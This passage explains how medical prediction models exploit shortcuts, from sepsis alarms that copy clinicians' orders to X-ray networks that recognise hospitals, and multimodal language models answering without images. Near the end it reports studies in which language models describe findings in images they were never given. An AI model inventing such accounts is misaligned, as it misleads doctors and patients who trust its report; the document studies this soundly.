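The pneumonia models had no data on treatment, but electronic health records now contain the drugs and tests that staff order, with the time of each order, and developers often use them as features. These entries reflect the staff's decisions as well as the patient's body. A doctor usually orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, because the patient seems to have an infection. The order is therefore evidence about the patient before the laboratory has done anything, and it can predict a bad outcome even if the result turns out normal:

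*test order ← doctor's worry ← patient's condition → death*

If the outcome is the condition itself, as in a model that detects infections, the order is an anticausal feature.

### The hour of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, compared how well the timing of laboratory tests and their results each predicted survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients who attended two large Boston hospitals in the year starting in July 2005. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one result per patient at random from that year. They counted a patient as surviving if the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

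For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The 22 associated with better survival included cholesterol tests and the PSA test for prostate disease, which these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows how much the timing of a test can matter. Among patients with a normal count, 94.3% survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Survival was lower still, at 78.9%, when a normal count came less than a day after the previous count. Doctors rarely order a blood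 test in the middle of the night, or repeat one within hours, unless they think the patient is ill.

For 210 of the tests, Agniel and colleagues could also fit models to two consecutive results per patient. They compared models that used the values of the results with models that used the hour, the day of the week and the gap between the tests. For 174 tests, the values, the timing or both predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the values did for 118 of those 174 (68%).

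Each model used only one type of test, so the study doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of results. Early-morning tests mostly come from patients staying in hospital, but adjusting for this explained only some of the 4 am effect. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day. Agniel and colleagues still object to treating the timing as noise, because it captures a doctor's impression of the patient that the record often omits. They also warn that a survival model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

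Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tried a similar idea on 42.9 million hospital admissions, training neural networks only on administrative data and the actions that clinicians had initiated. With demographic data, information available at admission and the charges from the first day, the AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures were close to published results for models that used full medical records. A high AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has found anything the clinicians had not. The similar results don't prove that the full-record models rely on clinicians' actions, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

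### An alarm that repeats the doctor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment improves survival, so many hospitals use software meant to warn staff of sepsis before they would otherwise notice it.

Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950 patients. A model that uses only the order gives a risk of 30% (40/135) to patients with an order and 1% (10/865) to everyone else. Its AUROC is 0.85, but before doctors order any cultures, it gives every patient the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. The model also puts the ten septic patients whom the doctors missed in its low-risk group, although they are the ones an alarm could help most. As with the scanner tag, external validation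 would not expose the problem at a hospital where doctors order cultures in the same way.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression fitted to data from three health care organisations, and its features included antibiotics. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

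*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

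The two groups defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing records. It set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, so its model was built to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition too imprecise to be useful in the clinic.

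The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by official criteria, but doctors often start treatment before a patient meets them. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore examined the model's predictions before treatment. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted clinicians as already suspecting sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

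| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The scoring method may have contributed to this, because Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score.

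The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also has more than one cause. Moving the cut-off earlier removes the clinicians' orders, but it also leaves the model with less information of every kind. To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the Epic model's larger fall therefore probably came from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest is consistent with reliance on the orders. The comparison model may also pick up clinicians' suspicion, though, since a worried nurse may measure vital signs more often.

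An Epic spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. This could be true even if alerts arrive after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Such an alert might still speed up antibiotics, for example by bringing the patient to a second clinician's attention. Testing this would require a trial like the one Cooper and colleagues suggested for pneumonia.

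### The updated model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses many small decision trees and can be adjusted to a hospital's own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems, including the University of Michigan. The AUROCs at the four sites were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. When the researchers moved the cut-off time to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier, they fell only to 0.80, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90.

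The evaluations differ in several ways besides the version of the model:

| | First version (Kamran and colleagues) | Second version (Wong, Currey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Data from three other organisations | Adjusted at each site before use |
| Patients | Admissions to one teaching hospital | Emergency visits and admissions at four health systems |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis | 3.6 days | 0.2 to 1.0 days |
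| Definition of sepsis | Either of two official American definitions | Sepsis-3, an international definition |
| AUROC before criteria | 0.62 | 0.82–0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' orders | 0.47 | 0.80–0.90 |

At two of the four sites, half of the patients without sepsis had left within about five hours. Many of them were probably easy to distinguish from septic patients, and the AUROC was highest at those sites. The first version, running silently in the background, also did better in this study than in earlier ones. It achieved AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, so the patients and definitions must account for some of the difference. But the second version beat it at every site on the same patients and, unlike the first, remained moderately accurate before the clinicians' orders. The second version is therefore better, though by less than the tables suggest.

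Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as predictors may have contributed to the first version's poor performance, and they describe the second version as a response to such criticisms. Clinicians' decisions still affect the evaluation, because they help determine who counts as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a case requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ failure, so a septic patient whom nobody treated would count as not having sepsis. The new model's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made patients count as cases. This would make the model look more accurate. However, the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

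The study also had to exclude septic patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a result from a standard blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model also raised many false alarms despite a good AUROC. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

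The measured accuracy also depends on how researchers combine a patient's scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse looking at a single score.

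A score computed before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria may still come late by clinicians' standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. They knew they were in a study, so they may have been more alert than on a busy ward.

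### Why this is not ordinary data leakage

Data leakage usually means that a model was fitted or tested with information that would not exist at the time of the prediction. For example, a model that predicts sepsis on Monday from a billing code added the following Friday relies on leaked data, and it will lose its accuracy when used on real patients. Developers can prevent this by reconstructing the record as it stood at the time of each prediction.

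A blood culture order passes that check, because it was in the record when the model produced its score. Kamran and colleagues still call the problem "label leakage". In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish leakage from legitimate use of the order that makes the model depend on a clinical judgment already made. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to decide which patients already under investigation need a bed in intensive care. For early warning, however, the order is missing when staff most need help, before anyone has become suspicious. It may also be missing on wards with too few staff to notice that a patient is getting worse.

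The same problem affects treatment in intensive care. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023) found that information recorded after treatment markedly improves predictions of death but cannot inform the treatment decision. For example, patients given a drug to raise their blood pressure are in more danger than most, but a doctor still deciding whether to give the drug cannot use that fact.

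Doutreligne and colleagues also show how treatment can affect who counts as a case. Albumin, a protein solution given by drip, costs more than salt solutions, so hospitals are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when they use it. For patients who receive only salt solutions, hospitals may enter the code just for the most severe cases. A researcher who selected patients by billing code would then compare a broad group on albumin with an unusually sick group without it, and would overestimate albumin's benefit.

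### Testing an alarm against the first sign of suspicion

Yang and colleagues propose that developers first state when they expect staff to use a model, then check where each important feature comes from and whether it exists at that stage. If the model is meant to work before clinicians suspect anything, they should choose an observable sign of suspicion in advance, such as a note or a test order. They should then measure accuracy on predictions made before that sign appears, and repeat the analysis with other plausible signs. Kamran and colleagues had already done much of this for sepsis.

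An alarm can come long before the recorded event and still come after the doctor. Let *t*ₐ be the time of the alarm, *t*ᵣ the first sign of suspicion and *t*ₑ the recorded onset of sepsis. Then

*t*ₑ − *t*ₐ = (*t*ᵣ − *t*ₐ) + (*t*ₑ − *t*ᵣ)

If a doctor orders a culture at 8:00, the alarm sounds at 9:00 and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 15:00, the alarm comes six hours before the recorded sepsis but an hour after the doctor's order. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the doctor's suspicion is always right and the model copies it. The model's AUROC is 1 and its warnings can precede the recorded event by any amount of time, but it adds nothing to what the doctor already knew.

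A model that copies doctors' suspicions also depends on how accurate those suspicions are. In another of their constructed examples, half of all patients are deteriorating. One group of clinicians judges correctly whether a patient is deteriorating 90% of the time and another group 60% of the time, and both order a test whenever they suspect deterioration. A model fitted to an equal mix of their patients gives a risk of 75% after an order and 25% without one. Among the second group's patients, its average squared error is 0.2625, worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a risk of 50%. Both groups order the test for half of their patients, so a hospital that monitored only the number of orders would not notice the difference.

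A developer may claim that a model not only predicts accurately but also recognises deterioration before clinicians do. Yang and colleagues propose three tests for this claim. In the first, reviewers or validated rules judge from the record up to a given moment whether the patient has departed from the expected course. For example, reviewers might assess a patient on the third day after pancreatic surgery using only the results available by 6:00, without knowing whether the patient later had complications. The second test compares the model's scores with these judgments and counts false alarms. The third checks whether the alarm came after the change had become recognisable but before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. Suppose that reviewers see nothing wrong at 6:00 but see a problem at 12:00, and a doctor orders a scan at 18:00. An alarm at 14:00 would support the claim, one at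 9:00 would be ambiguous, and one at 5:00 would be a forecast.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* is a viewpoint article with a mathematical appendix and analyses no patient data, so nobody yet knows how well reviewers would agree or how much their work would cost. The results also depend on which sign of suspicion is chosen. A doctor may worry for hours before writing anything down, and in a hospital that tests everyone for lactate on arrival, a lactate order doesn't indicate suspicion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that removing predictions made after the first order changes which patients remain and how common the outcome is among them. The difference between 0.62 and 0.47 therefore doesn't measure how much of the Epic model's performance came from clinicians' judgment.

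### The plausibility of an antibiotic order

Unlike the asthma rule, a rule that an antibiotic order raises the risk of sepsis is what a doctor would expect, since antibiotics treat infection. If the first Epic model had been additive, a doctor checking it for errors would probably have approved its scores for antibiotics, lactate tests and blood cultures.

A reviewer could still have found the problem by asking when and why each feature enters the record, and researchers did eventually criticise the use of antibiotics as a predictor. But that requires knowing how a ward works, as well as whether a feature is medically related to sepsis. Removing antibiotics from the model would not have solved the problem. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.55 for scores before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 for scores before the first lactate or culture order. The difference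 is partly because the diagnostic orders tended to come earlier.

Feature attributions have the same limitation. They can show that a model uses lactate orders, but not whether the orders came from a worried doctor or a routine protocol. Yang and colleagues prove that the two cases can produce identical data, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the hospital works.

A plausibility check could also reject the wrong feature. The hour of a white blood cell count looks like a strange predictor of three-year survival, and a doctor might well remove it while keeping the antibiotic order. Yet both features are informative largely because a clinician thought the patient was ill. The hour of the test helped predict survival at the Boston hospitals, but the antibiotic order is useless for warning a doctor who has not yet suspected sepsis.

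## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

A sepsis model's features are listed by name, so a doctor can see that an antibiotic order is among them and question its use. A neural network that reads X-rays starts from pixels, and nobody decides in advance what it will extract from them. The pixels reflect the patient's anatomy, but also the X-ray machine, the technician's markers, the patient's posture and the software that processed the file. If any of these differs between sick and healthy patients in the training data, the network can use it without its developers noticing.

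### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana hospital network. According to labels derived from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also differed, because a Mount Sinai image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

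The table shows the AUROC of three networks on new images from each source.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At Mount Sinai, the network trained on both hospitals was about as accurate as the network trained only there, and the same was true at the NIH. It seemed much better than the others on the pooled test set because of comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In about 74% of the pairs that the AUROC compares in that set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right without using any information about the lungs. In another 25% of the pairs,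 both patients came from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tested such a rule.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, the network identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty in an average of 36 of them. Each square's score also depends on the area around it, so these are not 36 independent clues. Still, cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital.

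Using X-rays from only one hospital would not have solved the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

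The pneumonia networks may not have used information about the hospital, even though another network could extract it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
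|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the pooled hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict it, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. As the prevalence became more unequal, the network did better on the pooled data and generally worse in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement on the pooled data, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

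The original network, trained on both hospitals, also scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than either network trained on one hospital, although the small number of cases makes this uncertain too. Its drop from 0.931 shows that the pooled test exaggerated its accuracy, but not that an Indiana hospital should have preferred one of the other two networks.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so every systematic difference between the collections also separated patients with the disease from those without it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined what networks learn from such data.

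DeGrave and colleagues first imitated the usual method, combining 112,120 negative images from the NIH with positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. They then assembled a second dataset that they expected to be cleaner, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain. A single hospital supplied the 96,270 negatives, and several hospitals supplied the 1,596 positives. The network trained on each dataset seemed almost perfect on new images from that dataset, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995. When each network was tested on the other dataset, the AUROCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so taking all the images from one region had not prevented the drop.

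Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This tested another possible explanation, that the published images showed obvious disease while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Their method compares the image *x* with a randomly chosen negative image *x*′. It blends one into the other and records how strongly the network's output *f* responds to each pixel *i* along the way:

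*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ]

Here *α* is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend, and E is the average over many values of *α* and many comparison images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. A radiologist would reject a network that relied on arrows, but a highlighted lung is harder to interpret, because the map shows which part of the image affected the network's output without showing what feature in that part mattered.

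The researchers therefore trained further networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. To make an image look positive, these networks made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually classified the altered images as the new class, so at least some of the changes affected their predictions, but this test could not show which changes did.

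Editing images by hand can test whether a model relies on a particular feature, one feature at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative patient's predicted risk rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's risk fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must also have been using something else, either signs of disease or another shortcut. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never changed the output as much. This kind of test gives clear evidence only about the features that someone thinks to edit.

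In an interview with Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*), DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Developers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a disease detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positives from negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, whereas three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. A network that responds to sharpness won't detect a text marker, so a clean result covers only the properties tested.

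### Why external validation can miss a shortcut

Some of the accuracy a model keeps at a new hospital may come from a shortcut rather than from recognising the disease. The scanner tag, for example, would still help predict the disease at a hospital that used its portable machine in the same way.

DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that networks trained to detect COVID-19 could use shortcuts that work in more than one dataset. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex in one dataset also worked on the other. If men tested positive more often in both, a COVID-19 network could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The position of the patient's shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in the two datasets. The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the COVID-19 networks' performance. This inference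 is reasonable, but they did not measure how much each shared shortcut contributed.

A shortcut can also fail the test even when it is easy to recognise everywhere. X-rays may pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and networks could recognise the direction in both datasets. In Valencia, 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones were front-to-back. In the other dataset, 26% of the images in the collection that supplied the positives were front-to-back, compared with 40% in the NIH collection. A network that associated front-to-back images with COVID-19 would therefore do badly when moved from Valencia to the other dataset, but it could do well at a hospital whose staff chose the direction as they did in Valencia.

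Some shortcuts come from medical practice that varies little between hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. Suppose a drain is visible on 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 2% of the others. A network that recognises only drains would have an AUROC of 0.89 at every hospital where these figures hold. Among untreated emergency patients, its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would give those with a collapsed lung a low risk. As with the sepsis model that relied on blood culture orders, the remedy is to test the network on patients who still need a diagnosis, here those without drains.

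### Hip fractures and balanced test sets

A balanced test set can reveal some shortcuts without data from a second hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They used a network pre-trained on everyday photographs to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers, then fitted models to predict 20 variables from those numbers.

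The model for fractures had an AUROC of 0.78. The same method identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98, and whether the doctor had marked the order as high priority with 0.79. A model trained without the image, using only hospital variables such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image to these variables did not improve the predictions.

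Badgeley and colleagues then paired each of the 207 test X-rays that had a fracture with one that did not. The image model's AUROC was 0.77 when they chose the pairs at random and 0.76 when they matched patients by age and sex. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. In this last test set, knowing the scanner or the patient's circumstances no longer helped to predict a fracture, but a model that detected the fractures themselves would have kept most of its accuracy.

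A hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Australia did keep its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.99 both before and after balancing. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the Australian network cropped the X-ray to the hip and processed that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas theirs shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299. They had also compressed their network's output to the ten combinations of numbers that varied most between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. These steps may have removed many of the signs of fracture before their model could use them. Their result shows that a fracture model can be fairly accurate without detecting fractures, but not that fracture models in general work this way.

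A balanced test set can still miss a problem, because researchers can balance it only on variables that somebody recorded. If Badgeley and colleagues had balanced only on age and sex, as many researchers would have done, they would have found nothing wrong. The Australian data had fewer variables to balance on. Matching can also make the task harder for legitimate reasons, because patients who have just fallen and need an urgent X-ray may have other injuries that resemble a fracture.

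The internal numbers used to identify the scanner came from a network trained on everyday photographs, which had not been trained to associate scanners with fractures. Predicting the scanner from these numbers therefore shows only that a fracture model could use that information. The evidence that this fracture model depended on such information came only from the balanced test set.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that such a model can still be useful when it makes the diagnosis by itself, because information about the patient's circumstances can improve its predictions, whether or not anyone realises that the model uses it. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with the patient's history, believing that the score reflects only the image, may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with patient data as if the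 two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model fitted to both kinds of data and 0.79 for patient data alone. The double counting therefore reduced the benefit of the image model but did not eliminate it.

### Covering the relevant anatomy

Masking lets researchers test for shortcuts without first listing the ones they suspect. They cover the part of the image where the disease should be visible and check whether the network can still detect the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024), using 93,203 chest X-rays from the hospital in Valencia that had supplied the negative images for the COVID-19 study. They trained some networks on full images, some on images without the lungs, and some on the lungs alone.

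Sourget and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays in which rectangles covered the lungs and hid their shape. These networks still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Even networks trained on full images did better with the lungs covered than with everything else covered. A radiology resident who looked at masked images found only 2 of 35 cases when the relevant region was missing.

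These results strongly suggest shortcuts, but some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate. Fluid around the lungs can extend beyond a mask that follows their outline, and an enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are missing. One of the resident's two correct answers was an enlarged heart. A sign may also be present even if a doctor can't see it. Images of isolated lungs look very different from the full X-rays used to train the network, which may explain part of its poor performance on them.

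Networks trained on the lungs alone did not work well elsewhere. On full X-rays from the NIH, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.55 for these networks, 0.62 for those trained on full images and 0.52 for those trained with the lungs hidden behind rectangles. The comparison favours the networks trained on full images, because the others were trained only on masked X-rays. But 0.62 is still poor, which suggests that a network can use the whole image and be unreliable at a new hospital.

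Masking can also miss a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina, some from eyes with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

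At first, the networks seemed to rely on the disc, as they should. The AUROC was 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone, but 0.58 with the disc covered and 0.44 with a rectangle around it covered. The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, leaving the healthy eyes unchanged, and the AUROC of the network trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. This network had evidently learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of disease. The effect may be weaker in networks trained on full photographs, where the edge of the disc is less conspicuous than the edge of a cut-out.

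This network would probably have passed a plausibility check. SHAP attributions highlighted the optic disc, where an eye doctor would look, but they could not show whether the network was comparing the disc with its hollow or just measuring the disc's size. Disc size varies between populations, so relying on it could cause more errors in some groups than in others. Doctors make a similar mistake, tending to overdiagnose glaucoma in eyes with large discs and to miss it in eyes with small ones.

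### Answering questions about missing images

The networks in these studies each did a narrow task, and most used designs from the 2010s. Hospitals can now consider multimodal language models, which accept text and images and answer questions in words. These models can take shortcuts by using the text instead of the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combined a short description of a patient with one or more images. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the images.

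| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 / 32.6 | 33.2 / 25.3 | – |

A good description of a patient may be enough for a diagnosis, so the small drop on the JAMA questions is not necessarily a fault in the models. The 175 selected questions are more revealing because four models scored between 34% and 38% without the image, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is better for a patient despite the low score.

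The wrong options partly explain GPT-5's accuracy without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, that accuracy fell to 20%. GPT-5 had either used clues in the original set of options or seen the published question during training. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, as expected if the model does use the image.

Removing the image shows how well a model can answer from text alone, but not how it answers when it has both. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but a model that ignored images would rarely have chosen the new answer, so the result indicates that both models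 partly rely on them.

Later models showed a similar pattern. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 83% of questions correctly with both text and image, but only 67% and 68% with the image alone, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the image while keeping the text reduced the accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, only from 76% to 72%. Misleading text reduced accuracy much more, often turning correct answers into wrong ones. Relying more on text can be sensible when it contains the patient's history, but it is dangerous when the text is wrong and the image would have revealed the error.

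*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared five multimodal models with two language models that received only the question. One of the text-only models, a version of MedGemma, outscored two of the multimodal models overall. It also beat the models that used the image on questions where the finding asked about was always present, though a tendency to answer "yes" would be enough to do well on these. The paper also cites a test on Italian medical questions in which replacing the image with a blank one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% but that of three other models by less than 10%.

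A language model can also give a reassuring explanation that is false. Gu and colleagues found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features that were not in the image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models readily described images they had not been given, including signs of disease. The models scored highly on medical tests without the images, but their scores fell markedly when the researchers told them that there was no image and asked them to guess. So if a hospital's software failed to attach an X-ray, a doctor could receive a plausible account of its findings, with nothing in the text to show that the model had never seen it.

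## Sex and race predicted from medical images without a known visible sign

Neural networks can predict a patient's sex or race from medical images in which doctors see no sign of either. The chest X-ray networks, by contrast, relied partly on things like metal markers and chest drains, which a radiologist can recognise once somebody points them out. Networks that predict sex probably don't exploit a flaw in the data, although a doctor who judges by plausibility might conclude that they do. For race, the evidence is mixed. Hospitals rarely need these predictions, but they matter because a network that diagnoses disease from the same images could pick up the patient's sex or race and use it.

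### Sex in photographs of the retina

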